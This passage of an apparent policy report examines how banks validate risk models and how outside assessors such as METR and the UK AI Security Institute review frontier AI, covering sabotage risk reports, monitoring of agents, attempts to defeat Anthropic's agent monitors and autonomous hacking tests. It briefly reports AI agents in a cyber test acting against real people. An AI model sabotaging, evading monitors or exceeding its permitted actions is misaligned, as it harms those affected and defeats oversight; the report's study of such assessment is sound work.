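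Ordinary checks could have caught this. Reviewing the spreadsheets might have exposed the formula, and comparing the new model with the old one would have shown the estimate halving while the positions grew. According to the task force, the reviewers focused on the method and on test results that the office supplied. They considered a comparison with the old model unnecessary because the new one was more sophisticated. They approved the model even though the office had too little data for a thorough back-test. The task force also found some evidence that pressure from the office had sped up the review. In May, the bank withdrew the model and restated the office's average first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million.

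The reviewers were therefore formally independent and had the power to refuse approval, but they used it badly, apparently in part because the people waiting for approval were in a hurry. It is far from certain that a stricter review would have prevented the loss, because the office might have ignored a correct VaR as it had ignored other warnings. It breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and the traders kept going. In February, a different risk measure projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which turned out to be almost exactly right. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage".

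Outside supervision failed too. The Senate investigators found that the OCC received notice of the limit breaches and the new model but did not ask why the reported risk had dropped so sharply. American and British regulators fined the bank $920 million in September 2013, more than a year after the losses.

Researchers have to compare many banks or many decisions to learn how often model review works. A single disaster cannot show this, because reviews that stop a bad model seldom become public.

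### The standing of risk officers

The best-known comparison of banks, Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2010), is about risk officers, the senior managers who oversee a bank's risks as a whole. They collected information by hand on how the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies organised risk management, and combined it into an index of strength and independence. In the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013, the index covers, among other things, whether a bank has a chief risk officer, whether that person is an executive and among the five best-paid, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. It also includes the experience of the board's risk committee and how often it meets. Relative pay is a good measure because it is public and, unlike a title, hard to fake, since a bank rarely pays a figurehead nearly as much as its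 chief executive.

Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, higher returns and lower "tail risk" (the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days) during it. In the 2012 version, Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks with higher scores had lower tail risk the following year, over the period from 1995 to 2010.

A cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case the officer would deserve little of the credit. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself at different times between 2000 and 2008, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in culture. They also allowed for the possibility that a bank's past risk influences its choice of controls, and the link held. But a new chief executive could tighten the controls and sell the riskiest assets in the same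 year, and the method would attribute the effect of the sale to the controls. The method could also understate the effect of the controls, since a bank may strengthen its risk department because it plans to take more risk. The study makes it plausible that a risk officer's standing matters, but doesn't prove it. It also doesn't isolate the effect of pay or rank, because the index combines several features, so a bank that only raised its risk officer's salary could not count on the same result.

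Tobias Berg's *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (2015) provides stronger causal evidence on a narrower question. Berg studied about 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank from 2008 to 2011. Loan officers handled the safer applications alone, but the bank required a risk manager to be involved when an applicant's data put the loan above a certain level of risk. The risk manager did not share the loan officer's interest in making the sale. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off were nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their later defaults is probably due to the risk manager. The default rate was more than 50% lower where a risk manager was involved.

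This design, called a regression discontinuity, comes close to a randomised experiment as long as loan officers cannot adjust applications to move them across the cut-off. Strictly, the result applies only to loans near the cut-off at one bank. It also leaves out any good loans that the risk managers blocked. Berg's risk managers were in an unusually strong position, with two advantages that a validator who reviews a model once a year lacks: they took part in each decision before the bank committed its money, and the bank's rules, not the loan officer, determined when they were called in.

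### Banks' own models and capital rules

Other studies examine what happens when a bank gains from a low estimate. International rules that took effect in 2007 and 2008 let large banks use their own models to calculate their required capital, which is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to 8% of a loan's risk-weighted value. If its model lowers the weight on a $100 million loan from 100% to 75%, the requirement falls from $8 million to $6 million. Banks needed their supervisor's permission to use such models and had to validate them regularly.

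Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German loan records in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016). Banks introduced the new models in stages, so a single bank had some loans under the models and others under the old fixed rules at the same time. The researchers could also compare different banks' loans to the same company. The models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans under the models had lower risk weights than loans under the fixed rules but defaulted more often. The banks charged higher interest on the loans under the models, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the extra risk.

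*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared how banks lending to the same borrower through a syndicated loan in the United States estimated the probability that the borrower would default. Because the borrower was the same, honest estimates should have differed only by chance or because of differences in method. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from low estimates, gave lower ones. Across a whole portfolio, banks' estimates differed by as much as one percentage point. The pattern also held within individual banks over time, so permanently worse models at weak banks can't fully explain it.

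Both studies support the claim that incentives biased the estimates, the German one more strongly because of the staged introduction. Neither measures what validators did, so the bias might have been larger without validation. But these models had passed internal review and, in Germany, received the supervisor's approval, and their estimates were still biased. A validator checking one bank's model could easily miss a bias of half a percentage point, since every modelling choice may be defensible. Plosser and Santos could see it because they had several estimates for the same borrower. Supervisors can make the same comparison with little effort, much as the repeat readings in Gujarat exposed false reports. It would also work for AI wherever several organisations assess the same model and someone collects all the results.

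### The 2026 revision

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew SR 11-7. The new text, attached to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the three elements of validation and the idea of effective challenge but drops much of the detail.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates using statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex methods, and no simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
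| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Independence | No stake in the result; judged by actions and outcomes | Enough to stay objective |
| Power over models | Control staff should be able to restrict use | Challengers need the standing to bring about changes |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Departures from the guidance | Supervisors expected banks to conform | No supervisory criticism |

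In the most debated sentence, the agencies write that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". The law firm Orrick, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), reads this as playing down independence. But the 2011 guidance also included a warning that separate reporting lines were only a means to an end. The larger change is that the new text no longer describes how to recognise an effective review. It omits the earlier sentence about a pattern of models changed because of validation, and the advice on validators' pay and their explicit authority to challenge developers.

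The first argument for the revision concerns how the old guidance was applied. Orrick notes complaints from the industry, and recent comments from the OCC, that it had become more prescriptive than its drafters intended, above all at small banks. The OCC had already told community banks that they need not validate every model annually, and that examiners would not criticise them solely for how often they did so, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*. The agencies now consider the guidance most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they want a bank to concentrate on models that are both inherently risky and important to its business. Validators who no longer have to write annual reports on minor spreadsheets have more time for the model behind the mortgage business. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a less overloaded overseer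 is better informed and has more real authority. The London Whale case also supports the emphasis on rigour, since the reviewers were separate from the traders and still missed elementary errors.

However, that case supports the opposing argument at least as well. The review lacked rigour partly because a powerful department wanted a quick answer, and structural independence is meant to protect reviewers from that kind of pressure. Rigour is also harder for an examiner to verify than a reporting line. The studies of capital models also support structural independence, because validators whose employer profits from a low estimate need protection as well as skill.

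The promise of no supervisory criticism may matter more than the wording on structure. Under SR 11-7, a validator could warn a reluctant manager that examiners would object to an unvalidated model. The warning gave validators, who might have had little authority themselves, some of the supervisor's authority. It has been weaker since April. Supervisors can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk, but those are more serious than a skipped review. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat, citing the growing risks from AI, has urged regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

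No one knows whether validation has improved or worsened since April. Researchers could find out by comparing banks on either side of the $30 billion threshold, if supervisors gave them access to validation records.

### Generative AI outside the guidance

The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Older kinds of AI model, such as those that score loan applications, remain covered. The exclusion makes some sense because SR 11-7 defined a model by its numerical estimates, and back-testing needs a forecast that turns out right or wrong. A chatbot's answer to a customer is often neither a numerical estimate nor a forecast. Detailed rules written in April 2026 might also have been out of date by the autumn.

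The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old framework fitted language models badly but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. Many banks have an AI committee and a list of approved tools, which can make a risk look managed when nobody has checked whether staff follow the policy. When one agent's output is another's input, an error can spread through a whole process even if the bank validated each agent separately. The article's closing test of risk ownership is whether a bank could name, without first making a phone call, the person who answers for each agent in its critical processes. British regulators already require banks to name senior managers who answer for particular areas.

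Banks must still manage the risk despite the exclusion. The agencies told them to apply their general risk management to whatever the guidance leaves out, and Stanley (2026) makes the same point to bankers in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. But a general duty gives a validator little to cite when arguing with a department that wants to launch an AI agent next week.

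Supervisors soon began to fill the gap. In April, the federal agencies announced a request for information on banks' use of AI (OCC, 2026, *Model Risk Management*). By June, supervisors were asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). In September, the umbrella group for state bank regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

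The most detailed step was the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners released on 4 November. The title follows an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence, so the document covers ordinary AI tools as well as very advanced ones. It has sixteen components, including testing, vendor risk and "independent challenge". The OCC advises examiners to give more weight to the consequences of failure and to how much a bank lets a system do on its own than to the system's technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

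Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists controls that include accountable executives, an owner for each use of AI, and authority to approve or refuse at important stages. The framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and has the "authority and practical ability to intervene". A supervisor who has a stop button but receives a thousand decisions a minute lacks that practical ability. A bank may also define in advance when staff should suspend a system and test whether they can do so.

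Almost all of this is optional, however. A bank "may" name owners, and its controls "could" become stricter as the stakes rise. It may also adjust how independent its validation is for each use. As Morrison Foerster points out, the framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards. An examiner can ask who is able to stop an AI agent and when that person last did so. If nobody can, the framework itself gives the examiner no grounds to demand a change. The examiner would have to show that the bank had broken a law or that its conduct was unsafe or unsound.

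## What outside assessors of frontier AI have seen and changed

Outside assessors of frontier AI have even less formal power than bank examiners. Nearly all work by agreement with the developer, which decides what they may see and sometimes whether they may publish. They can find problems and try to persuade the developer to act. In 2025 and 2026 they published several serious findings, but few published cases show a developer changing a safeguard in response.

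### Who assesses, and on what terms

Two government bodies do much of the testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the science ministry, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST. They jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024, when CAISI had a different name. AISI has since agreed to work with Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well.

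Among private assessors, the non-profit METR measures how long and difficult a task AI models can complete on their own, and reviews developers' arguments about risk. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research tests whether models are inclined to deceive people, and the company Irregular tests how well models can hack. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, separates assessors who produce new facts, such as test scores, from those who analyse evidence that mostly comes from the company. He finds it odd that writers on AI auditing so often treat these as one activity, since they seem to require very different skills.

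At the end of 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few could test a model early or read non-public material, and government institutes had tried some deeper forms of access. Evaluators' contracts were usually confidential, and developers' reports sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. Most assessments described a model at a single point in time.

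Outside assessors have the most freedom when the developer cannot refuse them access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the AI Security Institute did not need special access to compare two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models. In July 2026, it found that the two open-weight models' hacking skills matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

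### METR's review of a sabotage report

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of "sabotage", meaning actions by the model itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company asked METR to judge whether the evidence and reasoning supported that conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes how METR did this in unusual detail.

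Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and the full report, including five passages it cut from the public version. METR received the report on 11 February, sent back a draft review two weeks later and completed an updated version on 4 March.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. It had two main objections to Anthropic's reasoning. It doubted that the tests of the model's behaviour were sensitive enough, and it found very little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR said it would have been less confident if customers had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

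That reservation matters because evidence from public use comes too late to inform the decision to release a model. Relying on such evidence was reasonable for Opus 4.6, but the first major incident with a much more dangerous model might itself be catastrophic.

The private answers eased some of METR's concerns and added to others. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand, which largely settled the concern. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in the method of one experiment. The correction made that result less worrying but led METR to expect slightly more undiscovered flaws in the other experiments.

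Anthropic revised its report on 3 March, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. For example, METR had asked for a clearer account of the abilities a model would need for sabotage, preferably as testable claims. The revision improved an argument about a model that was already on the market.

Some of METR's recommendations would have changed a safeguard, such as the one to extend monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. A later assessor could easily check whether Anthropic did so.

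METR also assessed the five redactions and considered them reasonable overall, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. This kind of check would be a useful addition to the Illinois rules, under which companies explain their own redactions.

### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's next review concerned the danger that a model might automate research and development, and so speed up progress in a risky field beyond anyone's control. Opus 4.6 was too good for most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

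Eleven of the 16 at first said this was unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in Anthropic's employee survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen it. Employees could also see from the survey's title that its purpose concerned a particular danger level. The follow-up may have put pressure on the five people who had given the more worrying answers. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted this person as a no.

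METR saw the survey questions, but only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It agreed that the risk was very low but judged that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Its agreement depended on its own test results and on months of public use without a credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field of research.

METR began its review on 6 March. On 27 April, it sent Anthropic two versions, one about the report as it stood and one that allowed for expected corrections. METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one respondent had not answered and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools. METR judged the evidence inadequate in both versions. METR (2026) published both on 8 May and recommended the original to readers.

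### A British test of OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI rates its models' hacking skills under its own Preparedness Framework, and a higher rating requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. A developer has a commercial interest in a lower rating, so outside testing of these skills is especially valuable.

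In this case, however, OpenAI had already chosen the highest rating. In early August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its forthcoming Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this to internal evaluations and reports that the company then slowed Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the first of its kind. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also restricted access to the model's strongest hacking tools.

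On 1 December, AISI published its own test of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The test measured whether a model could break into a company network by itself when nobody had planted a way in. Earlier tests had used easier targets. In April, for instance, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company, on a network with no active defences (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). For the new simulation, Zero Energy, AISI had security specialists review the network's design. OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the results do not describe the public product (AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

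*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 only about one time in twenty, so the real rate in these conditions is probably higher. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists two caveats: the network had no security team watching it, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

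AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating. It fits the second half of the definition better than it fits a lower rating, though a test on one simulated network without defenders cannot show what the model would do against many real ones. A private test also points toward OpenAI's rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the success rate on hard tasks involving attacks on real software and hardware rose from 17% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, although neither model solved any tasks in the most difficult category.

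The published test came three months after the rating and after OpenAI had released both models, so it confirmed a decision already made, though AISI may have shared results with OpenAI privately before then. Even a late confirmation has some value, because a developer that expects a government test will find it riskier to choose too low a rating.

### A blind test of a Google model

Developers fear that assessors will leak a model, while assessors fear that developers will see the test questions and prepare the model for them. In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes frontier AI auditing, reported on a pilot meant to address both fears. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises it.

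AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused safety prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks. Google and AVERI first approved the program that would run the test. The prompts and the model, both encrypted, were then loaded into a secure enclave at Google. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose hardware can prove which program it is running. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts in a separate evaluation.

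The pilot was a test of the enclave method and used a small, cheap model that was far from Google's best by then. Still, when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January, they could cite only trials on small systems that were not in commercial use. Within eight months, the pilot had applied the method to a commercial model.

### What developers changed

In the clearest published case of outsiders changing safeguards, in 2025, CAISI and AISI repeatedly attacked OpenAI's products, waited for OpenAI to strengthen them and attacked again. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), OpenAI credits the work with specific fixes and with improvements to monitoring, product settings and policy enforcement. This is the developer's own account, but the details are plausible, and AISI also described its work with OpenAI and Anthropic the same month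 as a way to improve security.

| Case | Who found the problem | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's products, 2025 | CAISI and AISI | Safeguards |
| Anthropic's sabotage report, 2026 | METR | The text of the report |
| Anthropic's section on automated research, 2026 | METR | The text, through expected corrections |
| Development and release of Astra, August and September 2026 | OpenAI's own evaluators | The release and its safeguards |
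| AISI's test of the Astra models, December 2026 | AISI | Nothing reported in the first days |

The kind of finding probably explains much of this difference. A security flaw is specific, the developer can reproduce it, and fixing it rarely delays a product for long. When an assessor objects to an argument, the easiest response is to improve the argument. Anthropic could have responded to METR by running stronger tests or monitoring more of the model's work, but it could satisfy several of the objections by rewriting paragraphs.

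Correcting a risk report is still useful, because boards, customers and regulators may rely on it, and a false statement that all 16 employees agreed could mislead them. But if the model itself is unchanged, the correction reduces risk only when it leads someone to make a different decision later.

The public cases may also understate assessors' influence. A developer that delayed a model after a private warning might never announce it, and assessors bound by confidentiality could not disclose it. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. But OpenAI's decision to slow Astra shows that a developer's internal evaluators can affect a release, at least when the company's own rules require it to act on their findings.

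### The four AI Assurance Levels

An assessment deserves more confidence if the assessor had to take less on trust. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 so that readers could tell a three-week test from a thorough audit. The levels mostly concern how sure an auditor can be, so an audit at a high AAL could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are bad.

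| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model, a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's inner workings, decision records, interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
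| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, surprise inspections, several separate teams | That nobody has an unknown way around the checks or the encryption | Several million dollars a year |

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is roughly the step from assessing the design of controls to assessing their operating effectiveness. At AAL-1, an auditor can read that a company tests every model before launch and can notice an obvious gap in the policy. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, examines the record of a particular launch and asks several departments how people really made the decision. These checks can expose carelessness or cherry-picked results, but not a secret training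 project in a part of the company that the auditor never sampled.

Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice because even the best assessments were short, focused on one model and relied heavily on the company's statements. They counted METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at this level. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, but METR still had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith.

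A good audit result for a company's flagship product can also mislead people about the company's overall risk, even if the result is accurate. The company may have internal versions with fewer restrictions, or protect its public service well while leaving the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) easier to steal. The higher levels therefore cover more systems, the computing hardware and how the company makes decisions.

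AAL-3 was not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons. The auditor would have to account for the company's computing power well enough to rule out large undisclosed training runs, and monitor continuously for changes to the model. AAL-3 also requires several accredited auditors, a body that oversees them and funding from someone other than the developer. AAL-4 would add proof from the hardware and destructive tests of sample chips to detect tampering. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 with enough investment, but were unsure of both dates.

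### Has any assessment reached AAL-2?

They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in the first half of 2026. No published assessment appears to have claimed that level by early December, and those described above fall short of it. METR's reviews lasted three to nine weeks. During them, METR read internal documents and asked many questions, but it did not repeat a sample of Anthropic's tests or interview staff from several departments. An AAL-2 auditor would probably have spoken to the five employees whose answers changed, instead of reading summaries.

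AISI's test gave strong evidence about what a model can do, but did not examine how OpenAI makes decisions. Other projects have examined a single part of a company in more depth. METR has tried to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and AISI has done similar work at several companies. Each project covers one part of what AAL-2 requires.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* comes closer in one respect, since Buck classifies it as both producing facts and analysing evidence. But it withholds some details about which company did what and is deliberately written to make companies hard to compare, so an investor or regulator cannot use it to judge how far to trust a particular developer.

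Deeper audits are scarce partly because few organizations are willing to do them. AVERI does not intend to become a regular auditor. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, describes its role as running first pilots that others can build on. In *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues still thought California needed to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. The six companies that promised the White House they would hire auditors by the end of December could commission AAL-2 audits, but the pledge does not require that depth.

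### Secrecy, security and scarce expertise

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, supports outside assessment but wants it to fit the circumstances. According to its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), outsiders can confirm a developer's results, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum sees particular value in repeating a test when a model has scored just below a danger threshold, since a small scoring error could change the conclusion.

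The Forum also explains why developers do not give outside assessors unrestricted access. To repeat a test exactly, an assessor needs a nearly identical version of the model, the original questions and the scoring rules, and these may reveal trade secrets. Some of the equipment cannot be shared securely. Repeating every test takes a great deal of time and computing power, and few organisations can do the work well. The Forum concludes that outsiders can complement internal checks but not replace them, and that developers should involve them at the times and to the depth most likely to produce useful results.

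Secrecy and security are real concerns, because a copied model would be valuable to a rival or a hostile government, and assessors can cause accidents. AISI tightened its test environment in 2026 after AI agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. But the Forum's conclusion lets the developer decide how much scrutiny is useful, and a developer with something to hide would also prefer less scrutiny.

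Brundage and colleagues reply that other industries routinely share sensitive material with outsiders. Before a merger, for example, a separate team may read the other company's secrets if it stays out of decisions in which it could exploit them. AI developers could let auditors read documents on site, lend them monitored computers, or divide the work so that no auditor sees everything. The Google pilot supports this reply for question-and-answer tests, but an enclave doesn't help when auditors need to interview a manager about why they approved an exception.

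Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor given a million documents gets as little done as one given none. He thinks auditors primarily need access to people, because staff can explain which documents matter.

The shortage of expertise is harder to address. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, which would exclude almost every existing assessor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists in areas such as biology or security. This would make better use of scarce specialists but would not increase their number. Even strong assessors are running out of tests that are hard enough. In 2026, The Decoder reported that METR could barely measure the abilities of Anthropic's Claude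 Mythos.

### Dependence on access

Assessors, by contrast, worry that a developer will stop inviting those who displease it. The companies that METR evaluates have also given it access to their models and free usage for its research. When METR reviewed Anthropic's two reports, Anthropic had the right to remove sensitive information and to veto publication.

Anthropic did not use its veto on either review, even though one called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It asked for one change to the sabotage review, and METR then described a minor objection in less revealing terms. But two published reviews cannot show how a veto would affect a truly damaging one. Anthropic let METR announce throughout that a review was under way, which was a useful protection because the public would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow only removals of text.

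When an assessor reads confidential material and tells the public only that the risk looks low, readers have to trust the assessor's judgement as well as its honesty, and can check neither. Buck calls this practice "evidence-laundering" but doesn't mean it as an insult, because it can inform people while protecting legitimate secrets. METR reduces the problem by explaining its objections one by one and indicating where private evidence influenced them.

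Some assessors depend less on developers than others. Buck says Redwood would be sorry to lose its official relationships with developers but would survive. Government institutes are publicly funded, though AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic is still voluntary on both sides.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a conclusion merely because it was unfavourable. The arrangement would go well beyond the terms of METR's reviews, because the evaluators would have daily contact with staff and Anthropic would have no general veto over what they publish.

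The critics Krywko interviewed fear that evaluators with a desk and a staff badge would start to see employees as friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" and expects commercial and political motives to influence what the company redacts. The danger is real, but an evaluator who never meets the staff learns far less. Limited postings and a second assessor outside the company would keep most of the benefit, if the second assessor could read the unredacted findings.

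Another response is to penalise secrecy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors may do. Buck warns that these judgements can lose credibility, because employees who know that their company's security is good will dismiss a poor mark given only because the company withheld information. Assessors could avoid this by reporting their best estimate of the risk separately from a list of what they asked to see and the developer withheld.

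## Surveys and scorecards of who owns AI risk

Company surveys and scorecards of published policies show how often organisations say someone has the power to act on an assessor's findings, but not whether that person has ever stopped a system.

### How organisations assign ownership

The simplest arrangement is for each AI system to have an owner in the department that uses it, such as the clinical director responsible for the urgency model. This owner knows the work and can usually change it, but also benefits from keeping the system running.

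Other organisations appoint a chief AI officer for all their systems. One officer can set common rules and negotiate with a vendor that supplies several departments, but will know less about each use. The officer's powers are hard to tell from the title alone. Microsoft, for example, has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found no clear definition of the job in Microsoft's safety framework.

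A committee of the board has more authority than either, because the board supervises the chief executive. But it meets only a few times a year and depends on managers to tell it what is going wrong, so it is better at overseeing risk owners than at owning risks itself.

British financial regulators can hold a firm's most senior managers personally liable under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The regulators approve these managers before they start work, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can fine or ban the manager, but only if they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. This threat gives managers a strong reason to insist on the power to stop a faulty system. The regime has no separate role for AI, so responsibility usually falls to existing managers,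 such as the head of operations or of risk.

It is unclear what counts as reasonable steps when an AI agent chooses how to reach a goal. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites the Mills Review, a report for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on AI in retail finance. The review warns that the regulator may be unable to work out who was really responsible for a decision involving AI, and that the people responsible may lack meaningful control.

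Parliament's Treasury Committee examined whether regulators were doing enough about AI in finance. It reported in January 2026 and published the regulators' replies in April (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, denied that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Bank applies the same rules to AI as to other technology and keeps that policy under review. In October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complains that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026).

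The EU's Code of Practice for the most capable general-purpose models divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs. A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages the risk. The executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the heads of research and product, own it. The Code therefore allows several owners, each responsible for the risks from a different part of the business. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the owners but may not run those activities. Someone such as the head of internal audit assures the board that the arrangements are adequate. This is essentially the three lines model with a board committee above it.

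### What British financial firms report

In 2024, the Bank of England and the FCA asked financial firms about ownership in a survey for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. The 118 firms that responded included 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. The regulators listed 16 approaches to governance and asked firms which they used specifically for AI. Of the firms already using AI, 84% selected the most common approach, having an "accountable person or persons with responsibility for the AI framework".

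The regulators also asked each firm how well it understood the AI technologies in its operations, whether it had built or bought them. Of the firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 34% claimed "complete understanding" and 46% "partial understanding". Firms generally understood models from outside suppliers less well than their own.

The 84% and the 34% refer to different groups of firms, but converting them to counts allows a rough comparison. About 89 firms were using AI, so about 74 had an accountable person. About 100 were using it or planning to, so about 34 claimed complete understanding. Even if all 34 also had an accountable person, around 40 other firms had one without claiming complete understanding of their AI.

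The people in charge at those 40 firms may still have had power over their AI. A firm can understand a lot about its AI without having "complete" understanding, and a manager can suspend a model without understanding its mathematics. The answers also describe the firm's understanding, not the manager's. But a manager in a firm that only partly understands its AI will often have to rely on the vendor's account, which shifts real authority to the vendor.

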